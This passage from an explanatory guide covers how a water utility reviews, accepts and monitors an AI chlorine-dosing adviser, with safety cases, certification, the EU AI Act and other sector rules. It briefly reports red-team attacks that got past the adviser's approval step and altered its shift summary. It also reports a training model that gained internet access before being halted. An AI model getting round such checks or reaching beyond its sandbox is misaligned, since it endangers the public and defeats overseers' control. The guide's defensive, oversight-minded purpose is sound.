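OpenAI's reviews do not assess a model for chlorine dosing, so even when a model has passed all of them, the operator has to start its own review stages from the beginning. It can use OpenAI's results as evidence about the model.

### The safety case

By the end of the site test, the accepting authority may have hundreds of pages of results. A safety case organises them into an argument that the system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. It divides a main claim into smaller claims and gives the evidence for each.

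For the chlorine adviser, the main claim could be that the adviser will not make the town's water unsafe. Five smaller claims support it:

1. The controller rejects any dose change that the control-room operator has not approved.
2. The controller keeps every dose between a safe minimum and a safe maximum.
3. Nobody can change those limits from outside the plant.
4. The plant can return to a fixed dose in time.
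5. Staff notice when something is wrong with the adviser's advice.

*Institutional Red-Teaming* (Chen, 2026) proposes a template for AI safety cases that lists the hazard, the claims, the evidence, the defeaters and what needs continued monitoring. A defeater is a fact that would make a claim false or doubtful, so an open bypass finding is a defeater for every claim that relies on the bypassed safeguard.

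Claim 1 was that the controller rejects *any* unapproved change, so the 4 successes in 200 attempts before the repair were enough to defeat it. The company could have repaired the approval step, argued that the plant was safe without claim 1, or asked for acceptance of a more limited use in which people enter every dose. The second option would have failed at that point, because the controller had no minimum dose and claim 2 was also false. If a vendor's safety case has the same wording before and after a serious finding, the reviewer should ask which of these the vendor did.

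#### Why a safety case can mislead

The people who write a safety case usually want the system to run, and they can easily collect evidence for a conclusion they have already chosen. A Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, killing all 14 people on board, after the type's safety case had been approved. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that BAE Systems, which prepared the case, had left about 40 per cent of the hazards open and 30 per cent unclassified. The people involved had tended to assume that an aircraft with decades of service was safe anyway. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported the approval without properly checking the work.

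Haddon-Cave's findings are a reason to examine a safety case critically, and the safety case format makes that easier by showing which claim each piece of evidence supports. A panel can also have one member write the best argument that the system is unsafe. The accepting authority can then compare the two arguments and see which objections the safety case doesn't answer.

Good safety cases are harder to write for AI systems. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) describes them as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be difficult, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour. An operator's task is easier than OpenAI's because it can base its main claims on the controller and the pump, which engineers understand well. Only claim 5 in the list above depends much on what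 the language model does.

### The four possible decisions

| Decision | When it fits |
|---|---|
| Accept | The safety case holds for everything the project asked for |
| Accept with conditions | It holds as long as certain facts stay true, such as a working chlorine alarm |
| Restrict | It holds only if the AI does less than the project asked for |
| Reject | It doesn't hold for any use worth having, or the evidence is too thin to tell |

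Restrictions are usually stronger than conditions because engineers can build them into the equipment. For example, they can program a controller to reject the adviser's doses at night. A condition depends on people continuing to do something, so it needs an owner, a way to check it and a consequence if it isn't met. "Staff must remain vigilant" lacks all three. A better condition is "The shift supervisor tests the chlorine alarm every Monday, and the adviser goes offline if the test is missed or fails."

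Project teams often ask to start now and repair a weakness later. The accepting authority can agree only if the plant is safe enough in the meantime. NIST has authorising officials review a plan of action that lists each weakness, the planned correction and the reasons for accepting any weakness that will remain. Without interim protection, the town would bear the risk if the vendor missed the repair date.

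Under NIST's framework, an official can refuse an authorisation, or withdraw it later if someone breaks its terms or fails to keep up the monitoring. A refusal halts a system that is already running. At a water works, only the AI should halt, because the town still needs water. The record therefore has to state how the plant runs without the AI's advice.

### What the signed record must settle

NIST expects a decision document to give the decision, its terms, an end date or review schedule, and the events that may trigger an early review. For an AI system in a plant, the document also needs to state the system's exact configuration, what it may do, the open findings, the residual risk, the fallback to non-AI control, and any dissent.

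**Configuration** has to include the instructions the vendor gives the model, because a single sentence can change how an AI behaves. In Chen's experiment, three AI agents had to contribute enough resources to reach a shared target, and a rule decided which agent the game eliminated if they fell short. When a sentence in the rule named the poorest agent as the loser, one-round games eliminated a poorest agent 81 per cent of the time. Without that sentence, they did so 22 per cent of the time, although the payoffs were identical. The game is highly artificial and this test used one model, so the percentages can't be applied to dosing pumps. The result is still a good reason to record every instruction word for word and to treat any edit as a change to the system.

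**Residual risk** should name the people who could be hurt and the protections that remain, as in "The town's protection against a wrong dose depends on two settings in one controller." If the entry is only "low", the next accepting authority can't tell what anyone agreed to.

**Fallback** needs a trigger, a time limit and someone who has practised it. CISA and its partners want operators to set thresholds at which the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control. The trigger should be automatic wherever the process is fast. On 20 September 2026, according to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI's monitoring detected within 15 minutes that a model in training had gained limited internet access. A person began checking 3 minutes later, but OpenAI stopped the job only after two and a half hours. A job now stops automatically if the monitoring detects that a research model has reached the internet,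 and OpenAI can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The water works has only 20 minutes, so its controller should also switch automatically to the fixed dose when the alarm sounds, leaving people to investigate afterwards.

In OpenAI's system, the model's output also stops if the halt system itself fails. The controller at the water works should likewise return to the fixed dose if it loses contact with the alarm.

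### When management overrules a reviewer

Management can overrule a reviewer in three ways. First, the accepting authority may let the system run against the reviewer's advice, which is legitimate because the decision belongs to the authority. Second, a manager may change the reviewer's rating or close the finding, which is never acceptable because it falsifies the evidence. Third, a chief executive may order the accepting authority to sign. The chief executive should then sign instead, because the record must name the person who made the decision.

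An open decision to proceed should follow a fixed procedure:

1. The finding stays open, with its severity unchanged.
2. The accepting authority writes down the reasons, the evidence and any extra protection.
3. The reviewer can add a reply that nobody else may edit.
4. The board's audit committee receives both documents before the system starts, and so does the regulator if the law requires it.
5. The acceptance gets a shorter life than usual.

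The accepting authority can't use this procedure to accept a risk that the law forbids. Overruling a reviewer should not affect the reviewer's fee or future work.

Advice can also fail to reach the person who decides. The night before the space shuttle Challenger launched in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made its booster rockets, advised against launching in cold weather. Their managers withdrew the advice after NASA officials challenged it. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven crew. The presidential commission under William Rogers (1986) found that the officials who made the final launch decision did not know about the original written advice or the engineers' continuing objections. The panel at the water works sends its report directly to the operations director partly to prevent such omissions.

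OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* makes clear who has the final say on safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group recommends them, the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and the board's safety committee oversees those decisions. A plant should go further and show its committee any rejected recommendation before the system starts, while the committee can still object.

This may add weeks, but an AI adviser is rarely urgent, because the plant has been dosing chlorine without one for years. Project managers could be right to complain about such a delay for a replacement pump that the town needs urgently.

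### What ends an acceptance

Brundage and colleagues point out that an audit conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to state its assumptions and to lapse automatically when an important one no longer holds. They recommend periodic deep reviews, reviews after major changes, and continuous automated monitoring. Acceptance of an AI system at a plant should work the same way.

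| Event | What happens at once | What to review again |
|---|---|---|
| Model update, including edited instructions | The new version stays off the plant | All red-team tests of the AI, and normal operation; tests of an unchanged controller still count |
| New permission or connection | It stays switched off | The consequence grade, the reviewer's independence, both assessments and every safeguard on the new path |
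| Process change, such as a new water source | The AI gives advice only | The hazard analysis, the dose limits and the AI's accuracy; bypass results still count if the safeguards are the same |
| Drift past a set threshold | The AI gives advice only, or goes offline | The cause, and then whatever the correction changes |
| New bypass finding | The AI loses the permission that the safeguard protected | The finding from its first step, and every claim that relies on the safeguard |
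| Vendor notice of bad advice or actions | As for a new bypass finding | Whether the plant's version is affected, and if so, the same as for a new bypass finding |
| New accepting authority | The acceptance continues for a short, fixed period | The record and open findings, followed by a new signature; no new tests |
| Expiry date | The AI goes offline unless someone has renewed the acceptance | The whole record, reusing evidence that still applies |

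Drift means the AI becomes less accurate as conditions move away from its training data. The water works can detect it by comparing, every day, the adviser's proposals with the standard dosing calculation. For example, it could set the threshold at a difference of more than 10 per cent on three days in any week.

The table follows NIST's rule for a new accepting authority. The new authority reads the file and, if the risk is acceptable, signs and takes over responsibility. If the new authority has doubts, it can start a new review, or impose new terms without extending the end date.

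#### How much to repeat after a model update

Vendors often describe an update as minor and ask the operator to carry over the old results. NIST supports some reuse, because it tells organisations to reassess only the controls that a change affects. But it is hard to tell which behaviours a new language model has changed. When Chen ran the same game with seven AI models, the rule that eliminated the richest agent was the safest of five for Gemini 3 Pro, but the least safe for four of the other six models. Results for one model may therefore be wrong for its replacement, even if every rule around it stays the same.

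Requiring full retesting can also discourage upgrades. In OWASP's *NIST SP 800 37r1 FPD Appendix F* (2009), a page of comments on a draft of NIST's framework, Walter Houser warned that agencies might delay valuable upgrades to avoid a new authorisation. Houser wrote that many had already stopped treating any change as "significant" for the same reason. This is one practitioner's opinion, but the incentive is obvious. A plant that needs a month of testing for every update may delay a security repair or install it without reporting it.

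An operator can reduce retesting by basing the main claims of the safety case on the controller rather than on the model's own refusals. A model update then leaves most of the evidence valid, and the red team repeats only its tests of the adviser. If the claims rested on refusals, nearly all the evidence would expire with each update. The operator should also list the changes that count as significant before the vendor proposes any, so that nobody has to argue about the definition under pressure. When a security repair is urgent, the plant can take the adviser offline, install the repair and run on the fixed dose, with regular laboratory checks, until the retest is complete.

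#### How long an acceptance should last

An expiry date catches slow changes, such as staff turnover and fading manual skills, that trigger none of the other events. NIST lets organisations replace the date with ongoing authorisation once a system has passed a full initial review and a monitoring programme keeps the official informed. NIST doubts this is practical if people still do much of the monitoring by hand. A plant with its first AI system should therefore keep a fixed date.

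There is no established figure for how long an acceptance should last. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers its most capable models, and OpenAI has committed to considering at least every six months whether its reports on them need updating, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. Six months is also a reasonable first term for a plant, although those reports concern models in general rather than physical sites. Later terms can be longer if the record is good.

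#### Several plants with the same system

NIST allows a "type authorisation" for identical copies of a system at different sites. One official approves the common version, and an official at each site accepts the risk of using it there. Utilities that share a product review can do the same, with each accepting authority signing an acceptance that covers its own pumps, limits and staff. They also have to share new bypass findings. A finding at one plant should suspend the affected permission at every plant that runs the same version, until each has checked whether its own protections would hold.

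### The completed record at the water works

The adviser runs in advice-only mode for three months, including one storm. The vendor then asks for permission to send approved doses to the controller at all hours. The safety assessor supports this, provided both dose limits stay in force. The security assessor finds that the vendor's remote-support account could change those limits, so the control engineers fit a key switch that allows changes only at the controller.

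The finding about the adviser's shift summary is still open. The panel rates it negligible as long as nobody uses the summary to set a dose and the limits hold, but catastrophic if those protections fail.

The treatment engineer on the panel thinks one storm is too few and wants advice-only operation to continue. The operations director doesn't extend the trial but has the controller reject the adviser's doses whenever the river is muddy. The director also limits the adviser to the day shift, when two people are in the control room.

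| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Restrict, with conditions |
| Configuration | Exact versions of the adviser, its language model, its instructions and the controller program, with hashes |
| Permitted actions | Read plant data; propose doses; send a dose to the controller after the control-room operator approves it on the screen |
| Restrictions | Day shift only; advice only when the river is muddy; every dose within the controller's minimum and maximum |
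| Conditions | The shift supervisor tests the chlorine alarm weekly; the control engineer keeps the key to the dose limits; staff never set a dose from the shift summary. If any of these fails, the adviser goes offline |
| Closed finding | Approval step: 4 successes in 200 attempts before the repair, none in 300 afterwards; the upper bound is about 5 per cent under the panel's assumptions |
| Open finding | Shift summary: wording changed in 120 of 200 attempts; the vendor is working on a repair |
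| Residual risk | A wrong dose could harm the whole town, and protection against it depends mainly on two settings in one controller |
| Safety judgement | Acceptable while both dose limits work |
| Security judgement | Acceptable with the key switch fitted and the remote-support account closed except during supervised work |
| Fallback | The controller switches to a fixed dose when the alarm sounds or contact with it fails; staff check the dose by laboratory test within four hours and run one shift a month without the adviser |
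| Dissent | The treatment engineer wanted more storms in the trial; the vendor's engineer considers the day-shift limit unnecessary. The director's replies are attached |
| Events that end it early | Every event in the table above |
| Expiry | Six months after signature |
| Signed | The operations director, by name, with the date |

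## How acceptance differs from certification

Certificates can save a review panel work, because somebody has already checked part of the product. They do not make the rest a formality, though the vendor of the chlorine adviser might have argued that they did before the operations director signed. The people who issued the certificates have usually never seen the plant, and they are not responsible for what happens there.

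### The terms in ISO/IEC 17000

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), usually cited as ISO/IEC 17000, defines the vocabulary. Conformity assessment is the general term for demonstrating that something meets specified requirements. It includes several activities that people often confuse:

- **Inspection** means examining something and determining whether it meets detailed requirements, or general ones on the basis of professional judgement.
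- **Certification** is a statement by a third party that someone has demonstrated that the requirements are met. A third party is independent of the supplier and has no interest as a user.
- **Accreditation** is a third party's statement that a certifier, inspector or laboratory is competent, impartial and consistent.
- **Declaration** is a statement of conformity by the supplier itself.

Second parties include buyers, users, and outside firms that work on a buyer's behalf and under its control. The laboratory at the water works is therefore probably a second party, no matter how independent it is of the vendor, and its report is not a certificate.

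ISO/IEC 17000 has no special name for a second party's statement of conformity. Acceptance starts from such a statement and adds a decision to bear the risk. An accepting authority can refuse a system that meets every published requirement, because the requirements may leave out a hazard that matters at the plant where the system would be used.

| | Certification | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Object | A product, process, person or management system | One system, in one configuration at one site |
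| Criteria | A published standard | Whether the residual risk is tolerable at this plant, and lawful |
| Who decides | The certification body | The accepting authority |
| Who carries the risk | Still the operator | The operator, through a named person |
| Duration | Often three years, with periodic checks | A short fixed term, six months at the water works |
| What ends it | Expiry, or withdrawal by the body that issued it | Expiry, or any of the changes listed in the acceptance record |

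According to ISO/IEC 17000, a statement of conformity does not by itself provide a contractual or legal guarantee. An operator who wants compensation if a certified product fails has to write it into the purchase contract.

### What common certificates cover

| Certificate | What the certifier examines | What the operator still has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 62443-4-1 | How the vendor develops secure products | Whether this product resists attack |
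| IEC 62443-4-2 | The security functions of one component | Whether the plant uses those functions properly |
| IEC 62443-3-3 | The security functions of a complete control system | Whether the plant has the same version and layout |
| SIL certificate | Whether a component can serve in a safety function up to a given SIL | Whether the whole safety function reaches that SIL |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages AI | How a particular AI system behaves |

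#### Security certificates

ISASecure, a certification programme linked to the International Society of Automation, covers several parts of IEC 62443. Under part 4-1, the certifier examines the vendor's development process. ISASecure's *Security Development Lifecycle Security Assurance* (2022) allows a certificate that expires sooner if the vendor has not yet carried out every part of the process but seems ready to. An operator should check the expiry date and ask whether the vendor developed the adviser under the certified process or before it.

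Part 4-2 covers single components, such as a controller or a software application. IEC (2019) limits it to what a component is capable of, and excludes the security level a plant needs and the level it achieves. For example, a controller may support individual passwords but run at the plant with one shared password. According to ISASecure's *IEC 62443 CSA Certification*, a component needs more security functions at higher levels, but the vulnerability scan differs only in how much known risk may remain.

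ISASecure's *System Security Assurance (SSA) Certification* applies to a particular version of a complete control system in particular layouts, with a level for each security zone. ABB's *System 800xA is ISASecure®* describes a Level 1 certificate for version 6.1.1.x of a widely used control system. In IEC 62443, Level 1 means protection against casual or accidental misuse, and protection against deliberate attack begins at Level 2. The certifier also scans every component for known vulnerabilities. Such a scan would not have found the weakness in the approval step at the water works, because nobody knew about it until the red team got through.

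The certification that comes closest to acceptance is a newer ISASecure scheme for control systems installed at a site, in effect since 17 February 2026. ISASecure's *Automation and Control System Security Assurance (ACSSA) Certification* describes a three-year certificate with periodic checks. The evaluator examines the operator's procedures, risk assessment and service providers, and how the plant uses its equipment. Product certificates speed up the evaluation, but the scheme's main document, ISASecure's *Automation and Control System Security Assurance* (2026), does not require them. If the equipment lacks a required function, the operator can add a compensating measure or give a risk-based reason for doing without it.

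The operator chooses which equipment the evaluation covers and must itself manage everything inside that boundary. The current version of the scheme therefore excludes many cloud services. If the chlorine adviser ran on the vendor's servers, the site could hold a valid certificate that did not cover the adviser. The evaluator would only confirm that the operator's risk assessment had considered the connection. The scheme concerns security, so a certificate would not establish that the controller has a sensible minimum dose.

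An operator can instead order an inspection against the same criteria. The inspection report gives a result for each requirement at one point in time, and the certification report contains the same detail. Either report is more useful to a review panel than the certificate because it describes what the evaluator found.

#### SIL certificates

exida (2021) certified a controller from Emerson's DeltaV range of safety systems as "SIL 3 Capable". This means that the controller is good enough to use in a SIL 3 safety function if the rest of the function is good enough too. The certificate requires engineers to verify the SIL of each complete function, from sensor to valve or pump, and to follow the safety manual.

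The arithmetic shows why. For a simple component that staff test at regular intervals, the average probability of failure is roughly:

rate of undetected dangerous failures × test interval ÷ 2

The certificate lists 3 such failures per billion hours for the controller's common electronics, in the configuration that shuts the process down when power is lost. With a complete test once a year (8,760 hours), the average probability of failure is about 0.000013. Suppose the chlorine shutdown also needs a sensor with a failure probability of 0.004 and a pump cut-off with a failure probability of 0.008. The complete function then fails on about 0.012 of demands, which is only SIL 1, and a better controller would make almost no difference.

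*The 61508 Senior Management Hymn sheet* (2023) warns managers that it is "NOT at all unusual" for a collection of SIL 3 parts to achieve only SIL 1 or SIL 2 together. It comes from the 61508 Association, an industry group that promotes correct use of IEC 61508.

IEC 61508 requires a safety manual with the failure data, assumptions and limits that a plant's engineers need, but it does not require a certificate. The 61508 Association's *Functional Safety Certificates and Safety Manuals* (2022) concludes that a product with a certificate but no safety manual does not comply, and that certification alone is "neither sufficient nor necessary" to show that a design is adequately protected against systematic faults. Intertek (2026), which sells certification, also tells buyers that a certificate does not automatically make a product suitable for their safety function.

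NTNU's *Certification* points out that some certificates come from the manufacturer. These would be declarations under ISO/IEC 17000. The next surveillance audit listed on exida's certificate was due on 1 February 2024, so a buyer in 2026 should ask for the current version.

Vendors sometimes offer a product's history instead of a certificate. The 61508 Association's *The 61508 Purchasers Hymn sheet* (2017) advises that only the end user can claim a component is "proven in use", and only with substantial records from the same application, including records of the component's failures. A vendor's assurance that an AI adviser has run at 50 plants without trouble falls well short of this requirement.

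#### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI. Auditors check that the organisation has a policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and effects on people, and reviews its own performance. The standard sets no pass mark for an AI model. A vendor could hold the certificate and still sell an AI adviser whose approval step fails in 2 per cent of attacks, as long as the vendor has a working process for dealing with such failures.

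This is still useful to know, because a vendor without such a process may not tell its customers about a new bypass. The operator should check that the certificate covers the part of the company that makes the adviser.

Management certificates are easy to mistake for product certificates. SIL 3 appears prominently on one held by Phoenix Contact, an industrial equipment maker. But the auditors examined how the company manages functional safety, and the certificate includes a disclaimer about what is not approved.

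### Who checks the certifiers

Accreditation bodies assess certifiers of products and processes against ISO/IEC 17065, and certifiers of management systems against ISO/IEC 17021-1. ISO/IEC 17011 applies to the accreditation bodies themselves. ISASecure's *Secure and Certify Your Products to ISA/IEC 62443* describes this chain for ISASecure certifiers, which also need accreditation as test laboratories.

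ISASecure's rules for certifiers of development processes show what accreditation can add. Anyone who has advised a vendor on a product must wait two years before reviewing it or deciding on its certificate. The certifier may not sell the kind of product it audits. It also may not own more than 2 per cent of a company that supplies such products, or make significant sales to one, apart from certification. These rules remove several conflicts of interest, but the vendor still chooses and pays the certifier, just as the factories in Gujarat chose and paid their auditors.

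Accreditation also covers only the competence that a scheme requires. ISASecure's auditors need a technical background, security experience and enough knowledge of IEC 62443 to give a one-hour overview of it. The 2022 rules do not require experience in testing AI. An operator who wants an accredited certifier to judge a language model should ask whether anyone on the team has attacked one before.

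Accreditation is optional in functional safety. Accredited certificates have had more checks, but the 61508 Association notes that some are still poor, because accreditation bodies visit only occasionally and check samples. It also notes that some unaccredited certificates are good.

A buyer can verify a certifier's status in a few minutes. The *Certificate of Accreditation* (2025) from ANAB, an American accreditation body, lists three schemes for exida: ISASecure's scheme and exida's own schemes for functional safety and cybersecurity. The certificate expires on 1 December 2026 and is valid only with a current statement of scope, so anyone relying on it after that date needs to look up the renewal. Old contract wording can also cause trouble, because many contracts refer to the International Accreditation Forum (IAF). IAF's *What is certification?* (2021) now records that the forum closed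 on 1 January 2026, and the IAF website directs readers to Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated.

### Standards for AI in safety functions

A certifier needs requirements to certify against, and the international requirements for AI in safety functions are unfinished. ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in January 2024, is a technical report, which gives information but sets no requirements. An AI safety function therefore cannot be "certified to TR 5469", even if a vendor advertises it that way.

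TR 5469 is still a good guide to what an assessor should ask. It distinguishes between AI that is part of a safety function, AI that is outside the function but can still affect it, and AI that engineers have separated well enough that it has no effect. The chlorine adviser should be in the last group if it cannot change the controller's limits. The report also distinguishes between AI that existing safety standards can cover, AI that needs extra measures, and AI for which no adequate measures are known. Existing standards are unlikely to be able to cover a large language model.

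The TS 22440 series is meant to make this more usable, with requirements in part 1, guidance in part 2 and examples in part 3 (the committee draft mentioned earlier). ISO/IEC registered part 1 as a project in May 2024. According to BSI, the series will also cover the use of AI to design, develop and verify conventional safety functions. This use may affect plants sooner than AI inside the safety functions, because engineers already use AI to write code. Even when complete, the series will consist of technical specifications, which ISO and IEC use for subjects that are not yet ready for a full international standard.

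### When a certificate and an acceptance disagree

Suppose a vendor offers a town an AI adviser that has every kind of certificate described above. The adviser can send chlorine doses directly to the town's old controller, which cannot enforce a minimum dose. If the adviser sets the dose too low, water with too little chlorine reaches the town. The accepting authority should refuse this arrangement, even though every certificate is accurate.

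A second town considers an AI adviser from a small company with no certificates. The adviser receives plant data over a one-way link and can't send anything back. Staff enter each dose themselves, and the controller enforces a minimum and a maximum that the review panel has tested. The accepting authority can reasonably accept this system for advice once it has checked that staff notice bad recommendations.

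The operators reach different decisions because of the controllers and connections, which neither adviser's certificates would describe. An operator that requires certification in its tender would exclude the second company and might still buy the first product. A better tender would ask for the evidence behind any certificate, and for equivalent evidence from vendors without one. Sometimes a law or an insurer requires a certificate, and the system cannot run without it, however safe it is.

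If a certifier suspends or withdraws a certificate after the system has been accepted, the operator should treat this like a vendor's notice of a fault and review the safety case claims that depend on the certificate.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act classes some AI systems as high-risk and places most of the duties for them on the provider, meaning whoever develops the system and puts it on the market. A system can be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III. It can also be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs third-party assessment under the EU product laws listed in Annex I.

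Annex III includes AI intended as a safety component in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act's recitals give systems that monitor water pressure as an example, and exclude components used solely for cybersecurity. A model that screens chlorine doses for dangerous errors would probably qualify, but one that schedules maintenance visits probably would not. The chlorine adviser is harder to classify, because its purpose is to run the process efficiently but its failure could endanger people. The definition of a safety component in the Act as adopted in 2024 included parts whose failure endangers health and safety, so a cautious operator would plan for the adviser to be high-risk.

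Under Article 43(2), providers of these infrastructure systems follow an internal control procedure that involves no outside body. The provider checks its own quality management system, technical documentation and development process against the Act, then signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE mark. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. A CE mark on an AI safety component for a water works may therefore mean only that the vendor has judged its own product compliant.

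The operator is normally a "deployer", with lighter duties than the provider. It has to follow the instructions for use, assign human oversight to competent people, monitor the system, keep logs and report serious incidents. But an operator that gives a general-purpose language model a high-risk purpose becomes the provider and takes on all of that role's duties. A utility whose engineers connect a chatbot to a dosing system could become a provider without realising it.

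None of these high-risk duties applies yet. Amendments known as the Digital Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, days before the original deadline. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) gives the new dates.

| Type of high-risk AI | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, including safety components of water, gas, heating and electricity supply | 2 December 2027 (previously 2 August 2026) |
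| AI in products covered by the EU product laws in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that the requirements were delayed partly to give companies the standards and guidelines they need before they have to comply. An operator buying AI in the meantime can write the future requirements into the contract, because otherwise it may find in 2027 that the vendor never kept the required documents.

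### Rail and nuclear power

Railway signalling is not on the Annex III list, and the AI Act mostly leaves it to EU rail laws. Those laws require more independence than the AI Act does for water. Under Regulation 402/2013, a company that proposes a change to the railway system must decide whether the change is significant for safety. It considers how bad the consequences of a failure could be, how new and complex the change is, and how easily staff could monitor or reverse it. For a significant change, an independent assessment body must examine how the company managed the risks and whether the results are sound. The body must be accredited or officially recognised, and it follows the inspection standard ISO/IEC 17020.

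The proposing company still makes the decision. It can disagree with part of the assessment body's report, but it must justify and document the disagreement, and it must declare in writing that it has controlled the risks. This is close to the arrangement at the water works, except that the law imposes it. A rail authority must also authorise some changes. The weak point is the first step, because a company in a hurry has a reason to call a change insignificant. That label would be hard to defend for a language model that can affect signals.

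In nuclear power, the operator has to satisfy a regulator. British operators must classify changes to a plant by their importance to safety, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation can require its agreement before the most important ones go ahead. In the United States, federal rule 10 CFR 50.59 lets an operator make a change without prior approval only if it passes eight tests. One is that the change must not make it possible for an important safety component to fail with a result that nobody has analysed before. Adding AI to a safety system would probably fail that test, so the operator would need a licence amendment.

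A nuclear regulator's approval adds a second decision to the operator's acceptance but does not replace it, and the operator remains responsible after the regulator agrees. The drawback is that the second decision takes time and expert staff, which a country can provide more easily for a few dozen reactors than for thousands of waterworks.

### Rules in the United States

American rules for other infrastructure differ by sector. The rules below predate the current interest in AI agents and apply to control systems regardless of the technology they use.

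| Sector | Rule | What it means for AI in a control system |
|---|---|---|
| Main electricity grid | NERC's Critical Infrastructure Protection standards | The operator authorises changes to covered systems and checks that security controls still work afterwards |
| Drinking water | America's Water Infrastructure Act of 2018 | Systems serving more than 3,300 people assess their risks, including those to automated systems, every five years |
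| Rail | Federal Railroad Administration rules on train control | The regulator approves a safety plan for positive train control (automatic braking to prevent certain accidents), and can require independent assessment |
| Hazardous chemicals | OSHA's process safety management rule | The employer reviews the safety of a change before making it, and of a modified plant before start-up when the change is significant |

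Rail is the only sector in the table where a regulator approves the control system's safety case in advance. A water utility has to "certify" to the Environmental Protection Agency that it has completed its risk assessment, but this is the utility's own statement, or a "declaration" in the terms of ISO/IEC 17000. Federal rules also set limits for the treated water. When the water comes from rivers and lakes, the disinfectant level in water entering the pipes generally may not stay below 0.2 milligrams per litre for more than four hours. That rule protects the public whether a person or an AI chose the dose, but it doesn't require anyone to test the AI first.

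Congress had not passed a law on the most advanced AI models by early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three major proposals: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and the MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release. That approval would apply to the model, so a utility that connected the model to a pump would still have to decide whether its own plant was safe.

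### The case for and against mandatory certification

The EU AI Act lets a vendor assess its own safety component for a water supply, while a railway needs an outside assessor for a significant change. This difference is hard to justify by the possible harm, since contaminated water can kill as many people as a train crash. Supporters of mandatory third-party certification can also point out that most utilities cannot test an AI model themselves, whereas a certifier could test it once for all of them. A legal requirement would force vendors to open their records. It would also protect careful vendors from competitors who undercut them by skipping tests.

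A serious objection is that the standards are immature. Until the requirements in TS 22440 are settled, each certifier would have to invent its own, and vendors could choose the certifier with the easiest requirements. The EU postponed its own duties partly because the supporting standards were not ready. Supporters can reply that standards improve when people have to use them, but a certificate issued in the meantime might mean very little.

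Vendors also update AI models faster than certifiers can certify them. If certification takes three months and the vendor releases an update every month, customers must either run a version that is three updates old, possibly without security fixes, or run one that nobody has certified. ISASecure has procedures for extending a system certificate to later versions, and a certificate for the vendor's development process can remain valid after an update. These measures partly solve the problem, but they work less well for a language model, which needs new red-team tests after each update.

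Certification could falsely reassure buyers even if standards were perfect and certificates were issued instantly. Buyers already wrongly assume that a system built from SIL 3 parts is itself SIL 3. A compulsory certificate for "safe AI" would invite the same mistake. It would not make the first town's adviser any less dangerous, but a utility short of money might drop its own review because the law appeared to have dealt with the matter.

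Rail law offers a better starting point. Legislators could require an independent on-site assessment of any AI that can change a physical process in critical infrastructure, and leave acceptance with the operator. The assessor would examine the risks and the barriers around the AI, so assessments could begin before the AI standards are finished. They would also cover the controller and the connections, which product certification misses. AI that only gives advice could have a lighter check, but it would still need one because staff may follow bad advice.

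The main difficulty with acceptance is finding enough assessors who understand both AI and industrial plants. Utilities could share assessors, and the law could require acceptance first at the plants where a failure would hurt the most people. Product certification could stay voluntary until there are agreed requirements and some evidence that certified AI products resist attack better than uncertified ones. It could become compulsory first for parts that change slowly, such as controllers that enforce fixed limits, where certifiers already know what to test.
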